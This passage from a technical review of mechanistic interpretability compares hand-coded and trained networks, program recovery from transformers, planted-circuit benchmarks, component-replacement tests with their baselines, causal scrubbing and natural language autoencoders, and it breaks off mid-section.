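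An example with invented numbers shows how much two such networks can differ. Suppose there are two actions, and a middle layer records the Q-value of going left minus that of going right. In the trained network this gap is +4, +1, −1 or −4, equally often. In the hand-coded network it is +0.01 when left is better and −0.01 when right is better. The networks agree on every action, but using the hand-coded gap to reconstruct the trained one gives an FVE of about 0.006. Multiplying the hand-coded values by the best constant raises the FVE only to 0.74, because they don't record how much better the better action is. So the hand-coded network matches the trained network's behaviour without reproducing its representation, which differs in content as well as encoding.

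In November 2026 this kind of hand-coding became much less laborious. Researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of a small game-playing network in a single reply, given a description of the game and its source code. Astra had no tools, so it could neither train the network nor test it. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the experiment in a three-day sprint at the Alan Turing Institute. Their three Astra-written networks for Breakout, in which a paddle returns a ball to knock out bricks, scored 514, 550 and 307. The MIT group had reported a score of 517 for Astra's weights and 25 for a network of the same shape that the group trained by reinforcement learning, although Goworek and colleagues suspect that this training was poorly tuned.

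Astra was also asked for networks that play Breakout with the board mirrored or upside down, to check that it was not recalling a network it had seen. These networks scored 515 on average, while a network for the ordinary game scored almost nothing on the altered versions.

The Breakout network the researchers examined is easy to explain. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are non-zero. Two units register which way the ball is moving, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle towards that column. The network ignores the bricks. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each translated the weights back into Python without running the network, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tried.

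A network trained by reinforcement learning has very different weights. Nearly all of them are non-zero, their median size is 0.08, and none reaches 9. In Astra's written network, the median is 10 and the largest is 1,000. Astra's network plays well and has a complete explanation, but we learn very little from that explanation about how a trained network plays.

Results from slightly older models show that knowing what to compute is a different skill from knowing how to encode it in a network's weights. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, wrote a Python program that scored 580 at Breakout, but when Goworek and colleagues asked it to write the weights of a network, the network scored only about 31.

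Both skills depend on there being a program to write. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write networks for other control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and found that each implemented a controller known from textbooks. Goworek and colleagues tried a task with no such recipe by having Astra write networks to recognise handwritten digits without seeing any images. Astra designed detectors for strokes, loops and bars and matched them against several hand-drawn forms of each digit. Its networks were right 50 per cent of the time on average, compared with 10 per cent expected from guessing. But simply comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82 per cent, and training a network of the same shape gives 97. Astra's networks recognised most 0s and 1s but only about a fifth of the 9s. Astra did not write the kind of short program that Bushnaq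 expects to find behind a network's abilities, if one exists for reading digits.

### An embedding space made to order

A specification can also describe how representations relate to one another instead of what a network computes. Masato Amano, an independent inventor, gives a small example in the forum post *Design-First Embedding Construction*. An embedding assigns a vector to each word, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite ones. Amano listed 35 constraints on a vocabulary of 205 words. For example, "give" and "teach" should have a cosine of 0.95, and "happy" and "sad" one of −0.15. A standard optimizer took a fifth of a second to find 256-dimensional vectors that met every constraint exactly.

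This is weak evidence about anything except the optimizer, because a space of 256 dimensions can represent any consistent set of similarities among 205 words. If the unit vectors are the rows of a matrix V, the full table of cosines is G = VVᵀ. A table is consistent if it is symmetric, has ones on its diagonal, and gives no weighted sum of the vectors a negative squared length. Every such 205 × 205 table can be factored as VVᵀ with a V of 205 columns, and adding 51 columns of zeros brings the vectors to 256 dimensions.

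Some tables are inconsistent. If "give" has a cosine of 0.95 with "teach", and "teach" has a cosine of 0.95 with "explain", then the cosine of "give" and "explain" can't be lower than about 0.8. So zero error shows that Amano's requests were consistent with one another, but not that they were right. If someone swapped "give" and "sad" throughout the list, the same vectors with those two labels swapped would still fit perfectly.

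The constraints also specify the similarity of at most 35 of the 20,910 pairs of words. A real test would check whether the remaining similarities match those in a trained language model. Amano does not claim that they do. He offers the method for building small spaces with a known geometry, on which researchers might try out their tools. He says that he has built only one and has not tested how the method scales.

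### Programs recovered from trained networks

Other researchers start from a trained network and try to recover a program from it. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) automated this for recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a running summary in a vector h, the hidden state. Its method, MIPS, first looks for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly. Even this network's weights tend to look random, because training settles more or less by accident on one of many equivalent encodings of the hidden state. If the network updates its hidden state by a linear rule, one can replace h with Ah, for any invertible matrix A, and adjust the weights so that the outputs stay the same.

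MIPS removes some of this freedom by putting the weights into a standard form, then looks for discrete structure in the hidden states. Sometimes the hidden states lie on a regular grid. The values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, are 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, so MIPS maps them to those whole numbers. In other cases the hidden states form clusters. A network that adds binary numbers has four clusters, one for each combination of the output bit and the carry bit.

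There are 24 ways to match the four clusters to the bit combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11, and each gives a lookup table that reproduces the network equally well. MIPS writes a program for every assignment and keeps the shortest. This still doesn't identify a single assignment, since swapping the two bits throughout would give an equally short program.

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks with lists of numbers, after dropping tasks that their networks could not learn perfectly. MIPS produced a Python program that was 100 per cent accurate for 32 of them. GPT-4 Turbo, the language model they used for comparison, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The comparison dates from January 2024, and current language models are much better programmers, so it is weak evidence of how they would perform.

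Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, reverse what Tracr does by translating small GPT-2-style transformers, trained on formal tasks, into a RASP dialect called D-RASP. Its basic variables record each token and its position. The translation assumes that a fixed linear operation can replace layer normalization, which rescales each vector. If this holds exactly, some D-RASP program always produces the same outputs as the transformer, and a linear map recovers the residual stream at every layer from the program's variables.

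This program matches the network perfectly at every layer, but it is close to useless as an explanation because it needs a separate variable for every route information can take through the network. With four heads per layer, describing the residual stream takes 11 variables after one layer. Repeating the construction raises this to 56 after two layers and 1,406 after four. Many of the operations between these variables are still matrices and functions copied from the trained weights.

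Huang and colleagues therefore simplify the program. They train gates that switch off parts with little effect on the output, and replace the copied matrices and functions with simple primitives, such as "attend to the same token", where possible. They call the simplified program faithful if, on at least 90 per cent of inputs, it makes the same prediction as the original at every position that counted in training.

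This often worked for models that *length-generalize*, meaning they still solve the task on inputs longer than those in training. For a task that asks for the most common symbol, the recovered program counts each symbol and picks the one with the highest count. For copying a string, it finds the previous occurrence of the current token and outputs the token that followed it. For nested brackets, it counts the brackets. Researchers had already proposed these algorithms on theoretical grounds or from studying other networks.

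The method failed on models that did not length-generalize. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models rely on entangled mechanisms that no short program can describe. This is plausible, since a model that has learned the general rule is more likely to contain it in a compact form. But some of the failures may come from the method itself, because the assumption about layer normalization tends to hold for the models that generalize.

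The labels in a D-RASP program are less arbitrary than those of a trained reconstructor. A tally of symbols counts actual input tokens, so an analyst cannot relabel the count of "a" as the count of "b" without contradicting the input. But the programs still contain fitted parts, and the test of faithfulness compares only the predictions of the program and the model, and allows them to disagree on almost a tenth of inputs.

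### Networks with a planted answer

Researchers usually can't check whether an interpretability method explains a trained network correctly, because nobody knows how the network works. They could check the method on compiled networks, whose mechanism is known. Lindner and colleagues built Tracr partly so that others could test interpretability tools this way.

Compiled networks are unrealistically simple. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that most of their weights and activations are zero. They also lack superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. A method tuned on compiled networks might therefore fail on ordinary ones. Lindner and colleagues had tried to make theirs more realistic by training a single matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. This compression removed unneeded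 features and made less important ones overlap. But Gupta and colleagues note that parts of the network that were entirely zero before compression remain zero afterwards.

One solution is to train a new transformer to follow a known program. Researchers assign each step of the program to a component of the transformer, such as an attention head. During training, they run both on the same input, but replace a step's value in the program and the matching component's output in the transformer with those from another input. They penalise the transformer if its output then differs from the program's.

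Other researchers had trained networks this way before, but the method leaves a loophole. Suppose the target is 3x + 2 and the component assigned to x holds a = x. Two unassigned components might also hold b = x and c = x, and the network might output 3a + 2 + b − c. Because b and c cancel, the network gives the right answer on every input and responds correctly to every swap in a, even though b and c take part in the computation. Gupta and colleagues' stricter version also swaps values in the unassigned components and penalises any change in the output. This closes the loophole because a swap in b alone changes the answer.

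The result is INTERPBENCH, a set of 86 networks. Eighty-five implement programs that Tracr can compile, and one implements a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit for choosing between two names. Compared with networks compiled by Tracr, their weights are distributed much more like those of ordinary trained networks, and they behave more like ordinary networks when researchers remove the components that a circuit-finding method marks as unimportant.

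Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these networks to compare five methods of finding the circuit behind a behaviour. ACDC did significantly better than the version of subnetwork probing that selects whole components (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, using circuits worked out by hand, had left unclear which of the two was better. Edge attribution patching, a fast approximate method, did poorly in its basic form, but a refined version was competitive with ACDC.

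These networks could also help calibrate rebuilding tests. The training fixes where each variable is and what happens when it changes, but gradient descent determines the vectors that encode it. A researcher would know the true description of a component for every input, while a reconstructor would still have to learn a realistic encoding. Gupta and colleagues propose a related use, checking whether methods for finding features recover the program's variables. They did not try it, because each of their networks performs a single task and has too few features to show superposition.

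A method's failure on planted networks is more informative than its success, because a method that can't find a circuit in assigned components of a small, single-task network is unlikely to find one in a large language model. Success shows only that the method works under those conditions. An ordinary model performs many tasks and may spread a variable over several heads and layers, and for some trained networks Huang and colleagues found no short program. Error rates measured on planted networks therefore do not carry over to ordinary ones. Even within a planted network, the guarantee covers only the kind of input used in training.

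### When two networks share an interpretation

Someone who has written a network from a specification may want to know whether a trained network works the same way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test this without describing either mechanism. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

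To apply it, they make variants of each network by altering components that have no effect on the behaviour in question, which should leave the interpretation intact. They then measure how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's. The resulting score, called *congruity*, is 0 if a network is always closer to its own variants than to the other network, which makes the two easy to tell apart. It is 1 if the network is closer to its own variants only half the time, which makes the two indistinguishable.

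Sun and Toneva used networks with planted algorithms to calibrate congruity. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and inspect the result, and two look for duplicates by counting. They then used Gupta and colleagues' technique to train 100 variants of each program, all of which were right at least 96 per cent of the time. Accuracy alone could hardly distinguish the programs, but congruity was high between variants of the same program, averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs, and fell to 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

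Sun and Toneva also tested congruity on pretrained language models completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models of different sizes share one circuit for this task and Pythia models share another. Congruity scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could interpret a small model and apply the result to a larger one that shares its mechanism. Sun and Toneva could not explain why a few pairs from different families scored higher than expected.

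Congruity scores are hard to interpret without a comparison from the same setting. In another experiment, Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word with how it identifies parts of speech. Across all kinds of next word, congruity was 0.48, slightly higher than between two different ways of sorting a list. They used this figure as a baseline and found higher scores for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which they had expected to depend mainly on grammar. The method also requires knowing which components are irrelevant to the behaviour. For the language models, Sun and Toneva took the circuits for completing sentences from earlier work, and if those circuits are wrong, the variants may not share an interpretation.

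Congruity could still support a rebuilding test that doesn't need a trained reconstructor. A researcher would write a program, turn it into a family of realistic networks, and test whether the trained network can be distinguished from them. A high congruity score would be evidence that the network uses the same mechanism as the program, but not that the program's variables are named correctly.

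## Replacing parts of trained networks with specified versions

Congruity compares whole networks, but researchers can also test a specification inside a trained network. They replace one component with a part built from the specification and measure how much worse the network performs. The rest of the network is unchanged, so a mistake in the specification should make the network's answers worse if it affects something the network uses. Barnes relied on this reasoning when she proposed rebuilding a model component by component.

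A working replacement is evidence for a specification only if its builders worked from that specification. *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025) describes a procedure that replaces a network's layers in stages with modules of a different design. The procedure trains the new modules to match the old activations, then trains the finished network on the task. Someone could replace an entire network this way without learning what any layer does.

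### Baselines

The original network's performance sets the top of the scale for scoring a replacement, but the bottom is harder to choose. The simplest choice is the network's performance with the component's output set to zero. If that output is never normally near zero, the later layers receive a value unlike any they normally receive and may fail for that reason alone, which makes almost any replacement look good by comparison.

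In an invented example, the loss is 3.0 with the original component, 5.0 when its output is replaced with zeros, 3.2 when it is replaced with its mean, and 3.2 with the specified part. The specified part recovers 90 per cent of the performance lost with zeros, but none of that lost with the mean, because the mean is a constant and does equally well. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes a stricter baseline, the constant that gives the lowest loss.

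The baseline should also leave the same parts of the network intact as the test does. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) scores a set of neurons that supposedly does arithmetic in a language model. It measures how strongly the model favours the correct answer, then rescales the result between a baseline, which counts as zero, and the original model's score, as one can do with the loss. For the baseline, the researchers set every attention head and MLP neuron to its mean, but when they test the chosen neurons, they leave all the attention heads and the first 16 layers untouched. An empty set of neurons might therefore score above zero.

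Comparison with a random substitute of the same size helps with this problem. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested a circuit in an image model by removing everything else. On its own, the circuit did about as badly as a random set of features with the same number in each layer. With the most active 3 to 4 per cent of the other features restored, the circuit recovered nearly all of the original signal, while the random set recovered little however many were restored. Without the random set, one might have credited the recovery to the restored features alone.

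### Hand-written curve detectors

An early specification of this kind came from OpenAI's study of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Ten of its neurons respond to curves, each to a different range of orientations. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out how earlier layers produce these responses and used the main ideas to build curve detectors from scratch.

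The first layer of the design contains filters that respond to edges at particular angles. Later layers combine these to detect rough lines, then cleaner lines and slight curves, and finally curves. A curve detector has positive weights for short lines that lie along the curve it detects. The curve detectors are approximately rotated copies of one another, so one design covers all of them.

In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a 2020 talk, Olah called the result a "clean room reimplementation" of hundreds of neurons over five layers. A short Python program filled in the roughly 50,000 weights. People specified the design and the weights without copying the originals, and did not adjust them through training afterwards.

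Cammarata and colleagues compared the artificial and natural detectors on synthetic curves. The two sets responded in approximately the same way over a range of radii and orientations. The artificial detectors handled colours and textures less well, but the synthetic curves did not include these. The comparison is good evidence that the design can produce curve detectors, but it measures activations, not how much of its accuracy InceptionV1 would keep with the artificial detectors in place.

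Later work also raised doubts about whether single neurons were the right things to specify. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found more curve detectors in the gaps between the known orientations, using a sparse autoencoder, a trained network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that both the neurons and these extra detectors are fragments of one continuous representation of orientation. Its method grouped several directions together and recovered all orientations at once. It also showed that some curve neurons respond the same way when a curve turns by 180 degrees because they depend on a part of the representation that repeats twice in each full turn. Replacing the ten neurons with perfect copies would not have revealed this structure, even though the copies would have passed the test.

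### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, did replace parts of a working network and measure the loss. Their main example was the modular-addition network that Bushnaq accepted and that Palumbo and colleagues later tested against their axioms. It is a one-layer transformer that receives two numbers a and b, each from 0 to 112, and outputs the remainder when 113 divides their sum. Its algorithm depends on a school identity:

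cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

The network represents each number as an angle. For a whole number k, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The computation then goes as follows.

1. The embedding stores cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply and combine these to get cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the matching sine, sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
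3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for a given c, this step is only a weighted sum.
4. The network adds up these cosines over several frequencies and chooses the c with the highest total.

Taking the remainder requires no separate step. For example, if a = 100 and b = 50, the sum is 150 and the correct answer is 37. Because 150 and 37 differ by 113, which changes the angle by exactly k full turns, the cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at c = 37.

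With only one frequency, a wrong answer could score almost as high as the correct one. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores only about 1.4, because its cosines at the other four frequencies are lower.

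Researchers specified the form of this algorithm, read its five frequencies off the trained weights, and fitted the sizes of its terms to the network's activations and outputs. The hypothesis could have failed, because the identity requires coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and the measurement did not force that result. At frequency 14, for example, the cosine direction contained 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb). Across the ten directions, one for the sine and one for the cosine of each frequency, a single term of the predicted form explained between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance.

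Nanda and colleagues then put these approximations into the network.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 433 of the 512 MLP neurons replaced by fitted formulas in sines and cosines | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| MLP activations reduced to the ten predicted directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Each MLP neuron reduced to its cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) terms | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Outputs replaced by a weighted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
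| The ten predicted directions removed | 5.27 |

Performance recovered fully, and sometimes slightly exceeded the original. The first five losses are so close to zero that their differences have no practical importance. The last loss, from the network without its ten directions, is higher than the loss from guessing evenly among 113 answers (ln 113, about 4.7).

A lower loss also means that the replacement is not an exact copy. The five cosines explain 95 per cent of the variance in the outputs, and the network does better without the rest. Nanda and colleagues take the improvement as support for their account, which is reasonable if the remainder is noise or the residue of memorized examples, but the lower loss does not rule out a second, weaker mechanism. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), other researchers trained networks on modular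 addition that learned a different algorithm, called "pizza" where this one is called "clock", and some networks ran several algorithms in parallel. Nanda and colleagues found broadly similar results when they varied the number of layers, the training data and the modulus, but the explanation still has to be checked for each new network.

When a replacement performs worse than the original, the gap shows how much the specification omits. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) studies a small network that spreads each input feature over a set of neurons, called its codeword. The researchers kept the trained codewords but replaced all the weights using three numbers: one for connections inside a codeword, one for connections outside it, and one for the scale of the output. The resulting loss was 1.13 times the original. Restoring the individual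 input weights reduced it to 1.05 times the original, but the researchers do not fully understand what those weights encode.

### Predicting a unit from its description

Writing formulas for every unit in a language model would take far too long. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI automated both describing the units and checking the descriptions. One language model writes a short description of a unit based on passages that activate it. Another uses the description to predict how active the unit will be at each token of new text. This is called *simulation scoring*, and the score is usually the correlation between the predicted and real activities.

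Correlation is unaffected by errors of scale and offset. Suppose a unit's real activities on four tokens are 0, 0, 0 and 5, and the simulator predicts 2, 2, 2 and 4. The correlation is 1. But if the predictions replaced the real values in the network, the unit would be active on every token.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried this harder test. They worked with the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, and began by training a *transcoder* to imitate the layer's MLP. A transcoder gives the same kind of output as the MLP but passes through a much larger set of units, called latents, of which only a few are active at once. Theirs had 32,768 latents and computed

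f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

Here x is the MLP's input. The first matrix, W₁, computes how active each latent should be, and TopK keeps the 32 highest values and sets the others to zero. The second matrix, W₂, holds one output vector for each latent and adds up the vectors of the active latents. The W_skip term is a shortcut from the input to the output that bypasses the latents.

An automated pipeline wrote a one-sentence description of each latent. Paulo and Belrose then replaced W₁ with Llama 3 Instruct 8B, a general-purpose language model. For each latent, Llama read the description and a passage of text, and rated from 0 to 9 how well the last token fitted the description. They averaged the ratings, weighted by the probability Llama gave each one. Testing 10,000 passages took about 327 million predictions. They left the trained output vectors and the shortcut unchanged,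 so the descriptions determined only which latents were active and how strongly.

Llama's raw predictions were far too high. To correct them, Paulo and Belrose used *quantile normalization*, which keeps the order of the predictions for each latent but changes their values to match the distribution of its real activity. The highest prediction is replaced with the highest real activity, the second highest with the second highest, and so on. If a latent is active on one token in a thousand, all but the top thousandth of its predictions become zero.

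Pythia's original loss on these passages was 3.19. To gauge the size of the increases, Paulo and Belrose compared each altered model with checkpoints saved earlier in Pythia's training.

| What replaces the sixth MLP | Comparable Pythia checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with its real latent activities | 25% of the training data |
| Transcoder with all latents simulated from descriptions | 10–15% |
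| A vector of zeros | about the same as the row above |
| Simulated latents without quantile normalization | hardly trained at all |

So the descriptions did little or no better than deleting the component. Even this result may overstate their contribution. If a simulator predicted that every latent was inactive, the formula would still output W_skip x + b₂, and b₂ was initialized to the MLP's mean output. Comparing against those two terms alone would measure the descriptions' contribution more directly.

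When Paulo and Belrose replaced only some of the latents, choosing those with the best-scoring descriptions did less damage, while choosing at random gave a worse result than zeroing. Without normalization, the model performed unacceptably with simulated values for even a fifth of its latents. Normalizing with 1,000 passages instead of 10,000 also made the loss much worse. This is unsurprising because an average latent is active on about one token in 1,024, so a sample of 1,000 contains roughly one example of it being active.

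The best variant used the real distribution of activities in the test passages, and it beat zeroing. But that distribution includes how often each latent was active in the test, which a simulator working from descriptions would not have. Paulo and Belrose expect that ordinary normalization would approach this result with 100,000 passages, which was more than they had the resources to run. They repeated the main experiment with a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at the same layer. The autoencoder alone reduced Pythia to the level of a checkpoint trained on about 10 per cent of the data, and simulating its latents again did about as badly as zeroing them.

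### How good descriptions fail together

Paulo and Belrose blame false positives. At each token, 32 latents are active and 32,736 are not. Suppose a simulator catches every active latent and correctly rejects 99 per cent of the inactive ones (a *specificity* of 99 per cent). On a balanced test of 100 passages where a latent is active and 100 where it is not, it would make about one mistake, and most people would call the description excellent.

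But 1 per cent of 32,736 is 327, so the simulator marks 359 latents as active when only 32 are.

| Specificity | False positives per token | Share of marked latents that are really active |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 33 | 49% |
| 99% | 327 | 9% |
| 80% | 6,547 | 0.5% |

In practice, the average specificity was around 80 per cent. TopK limits the number of false positives by keeping only the 32 highest predictions, but those can still be wrong. If the simulator ranked the marked latents at random, about three of the 32 would be correct at a specificity of 99 per cent, and usually none at 80 per cent.

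Quantile normalization reduces false positives by setting most predictions to zero, but it also removes many correct ones. Suppose a latent is active in 10 of 10,000 passages, and the simulator gives high ratings to those 10 and to 100 others. Normalization keeps roughly the 10 highest-rated passages, and most of those will be false positives unless the simulator ranks the truly active passages above the others. A description such as "words about cooking" might predict a latent's activity quite well and still not distinguish it from fifty other latents that respond to particular kinds of cooking. Paulo and Belrose suggest writing descriptions from pairs of similar latents, so that each description includes what distinguishes its latent from the other.

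This experiment is much less open to the relabelling problem than a test with a trained reconstructor, because Llama used descriptions in ordinary English and was never trained on pairs of descriptions and activations. The normalization could rescale each latent's predictions but not assign them to another latent, so consistently swapping descriptions would have caused errors. This strictness also makes a failure harder to interpret. The descriptions may have been too vague, or Llama may have made wrong predictions where a better model would have made correct ones from the same descriptions.

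Šekrst and Geld point out that an explanation found in a substitute model applies to the original only as far as the substitute is faithful to it. They compare this to studying a model organism, such as mice, to learn about people. Here the substitute is a transcoder, and the sentences describe its latents. Even before any latent is simulated, using the transcoder makes Pythia perform as if it had been trained on only a quarter of its data.

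### Swapping in the network's own activations

*Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, avoids having to convert descriptions into numbers. It takes all its replacement activations from the network itself, so it needs no fitted map. The method assumes that an interpretation implies which activations can be exchanged without changing the network's behaviour. If a component records only whether a sentence is a question, replacing its activation for one question with its activation for another should make no difference. The test swaps in activations from randomly chosen inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, then checks whether the network's behaviour stays the same.

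In the face network described earlier, we might claim that the left-pair entry records only whether the left-hand faces match, that the right-pair entry does the same for the right-hand faces, and that brightness is irrelevant. To test this, we run the network on one set of photographs. We then replace the left-pair entry with one from another set that has the same left-hand result (match or no match), the right-pair entry with one from a third set that has the same right-hand result, and the brightness entry with one from any set. The network's answers do not change, so ΔL is 0.

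Suppose we wrongly claim that the left-pair entry records brightness. We would then copy the entry from any equally bright set, and half the copied values would be wrong, so the network would answer with 99 per cent confidence but be right only half the time. This gives a ΔL of about 2.3, whereas setting the entry to zero gives 0.68. A false hypothesis can therefore raise the loss more than deletion does, because the later layers receive wrong information rather than none.

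For a deeper network, the procedure works backwards from the output and makes a similar exchange at each step of the hypothesis. Redwood Research used it to refine explanations of how a small language model does induction (continuing a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of it) and how another small model decides whether brackets balance.

Causal scrubbing tests how a hypothesis groups inputs, but it doesn't test the names of the groups. We could call a matching pair "different" and a mismatched pair "same" without changing which activations the test swaps. But if we mixed up "French" and "question", the test could detect the error, because French texts and questions usually form different groups.

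Cautious hypotheses also pass the test more easily. If we claimed that brightness mattered too, we would only swap between equally bright photographs, and ΔL would still be 0. In the extreme, a hypothesis that every detail of the input matters permits no swaps and passes automatically. A good score is therefore weak evidence unless the hypothesis also allows much of the input to change.

Finally, researchers must choose what to measure. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* defines the behaviour to be explained as an average over a set of inputs, such as the average loss, because matching the full spread of outputs would require explaining the network's noise as well as its successes. This reason is sensible, but an average can hide errors that cancel out, since swaps that improve some answers can offset swaps that worsen others.

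### Programs in place of attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had more success than Paulo and Belrose by describing components in code. They worked with attention heads, each of which produces an attention pattern, a table of how much weight each token gives to the others. Claude Sonnet 4 read a summary of each head's patterns on simple children's stories and wrote a Python function to predict the pattern from the text alone. It could revise the function once, after seeing where the predictions were good and bad. This produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in four language models, for about $150.

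To score a program, they divided the overlap between its pattern A′ and the real pattern A by their combined extent:

IoU = Σ min(A, A′) / Σ max(A, A′)

Suppose a token attends to the first token with a weight of 0.8 and to the previous one with a weight of 0.2, and a program predicts a weight of 1 for the first token. The intersection is 0.8 and the union is 1.2, so the IoU is 0.67.

Hayes and colleagues searched all the programs for each model to find the best match for each head. For 95.8 per cent of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9 per cent in TinyLlama, the best match was a program meant to describe a different head. In TinyLlama, this search raised the average IoU from 0.28 to 0.67. The search is a form of fitting, though a modest one, because choosing among TinyLlama's 704 programs allows fewer than ten bits of adjustment per head, far less than training a reconstructor does.

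They then inserted the programs' patterns into the running models, starting with the best matches. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, rose by as little as 16 per cent on average, which corresponds to a ΔL of about 0.15. Hayes and colleagues believe these are the first programs of this kind to work inside modern language models.

The baselines make the result more convincing but less dramatic. Programs from the wrong category raised perplexity by more than 1,000 per cent by the time 5 to 10 per cent of heads had been replaced, so the models are clearly sensitive to which pattern they receive. However, the categories overlap, and deletion did much less harm than a wrong program, as it did in the face network. In GPT-2 and Llama 3B, the right programs did less harm than deletion at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable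 until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted.

Hayes and colleagues also report that 30 to 40 per cent of heads can be replaced without a significant loss on question-answering tests. A comparison with deletion weakens this evidence. On those tests, deleting heads did about as well as replacing them until roughly half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Many of the best-fitting programs attend only to the first token, a common pattern in heads that contribute little on a given input. The programs do better than deletion only once the replaced heads include ones that matter to the models' performance.

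Each program also specifies only which positions a head attends to. The trained matrices still determine what information the head copies and how it affects the rest of the network, so a full specification of the head would have to cover them too.

Fitted replacements that nobody has to describe can come closer to the original. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a language model's weights into many small parts, meant to correspond to separate mechanisms. The resulting model has a loss between 2.72 and 3.02, depending on how the researchers switch parts off, compared with 2.71 for the original. Much as Paulo and Belrose did with checkpoints, the researchers also report the share of the original's training computation that it took to reach the same loss. This share is about 82 per cent with all the parts switched on except a leftover component, which training makes as unimportant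 as possible, and around 27 per cent with parts switched off at random. For comparison, the paper cites a score of 10 per cent for a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents that replaced a single layer of GPT-4. These figures come from different models and different kinds of replacement, so they give only a rough ranking. The parts are still learned matrices, and testing a description of one would require building its replacement from that description.

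## Rebuilding activations from written descriptions

Paulo and Belrose needed thousands of descriptions to rebuild one layer, and the small errors in them added up. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation in a single passage of English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs on three of Anthropic's Claude models and recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the models' activations from text alone. But the training rewarded accurate reconstructions whether or not the text was true, so believing the descriptions requires other evidence.

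### How the two models work

An NLA explains the activations of one language model, the target, at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through. The *verbalizer* is a copy of the target. Its input is a fixed prompt that asks for a description and contains a placeholder token. The verbalizer looks up a vector for each token in the prompt, and the researchers replace the placeholder's vector with the activation h. In the versions for open models, they first make h much longer than a usual input vector, which they suspect helps it pass through the early layers intact. The verbalizer then writes four or five short paragraphs, without access to the text that the target was processing.

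The *reconstructor* is another copy of the target, cut off after the layer that h came from. It reads the description, z, inside a fixed prompt and produces an activation g(z) at the last token. As Šekrst and Geld point out, this is not yet the activation the researchers want, because it comes from a model that has read a description in a prompt instead of the original text. A learned affine map, made up of a matrix A and a vector b, does the conversion:

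R(z) = A g(z) + b

The researchers scale all the vectors to length 1, then train to minimise the average squared distance between original and copy, E‖h − R(z)‖². Denamganaï notes in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that this scaling discards the activation's length, so the loss depends only on the angle θ between the two vectors, since ‖h − R(z)‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ. The average squared distance of unit vectors from their mean is at most 1, so an FVE of 0.7 implies an average cosine of at least 0.85.

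### Training

The researchers first initialized both models as plain copies of the target. This made training unstable because the verbalizer, which had never received a late-layer activation as input, wrote nonsense.

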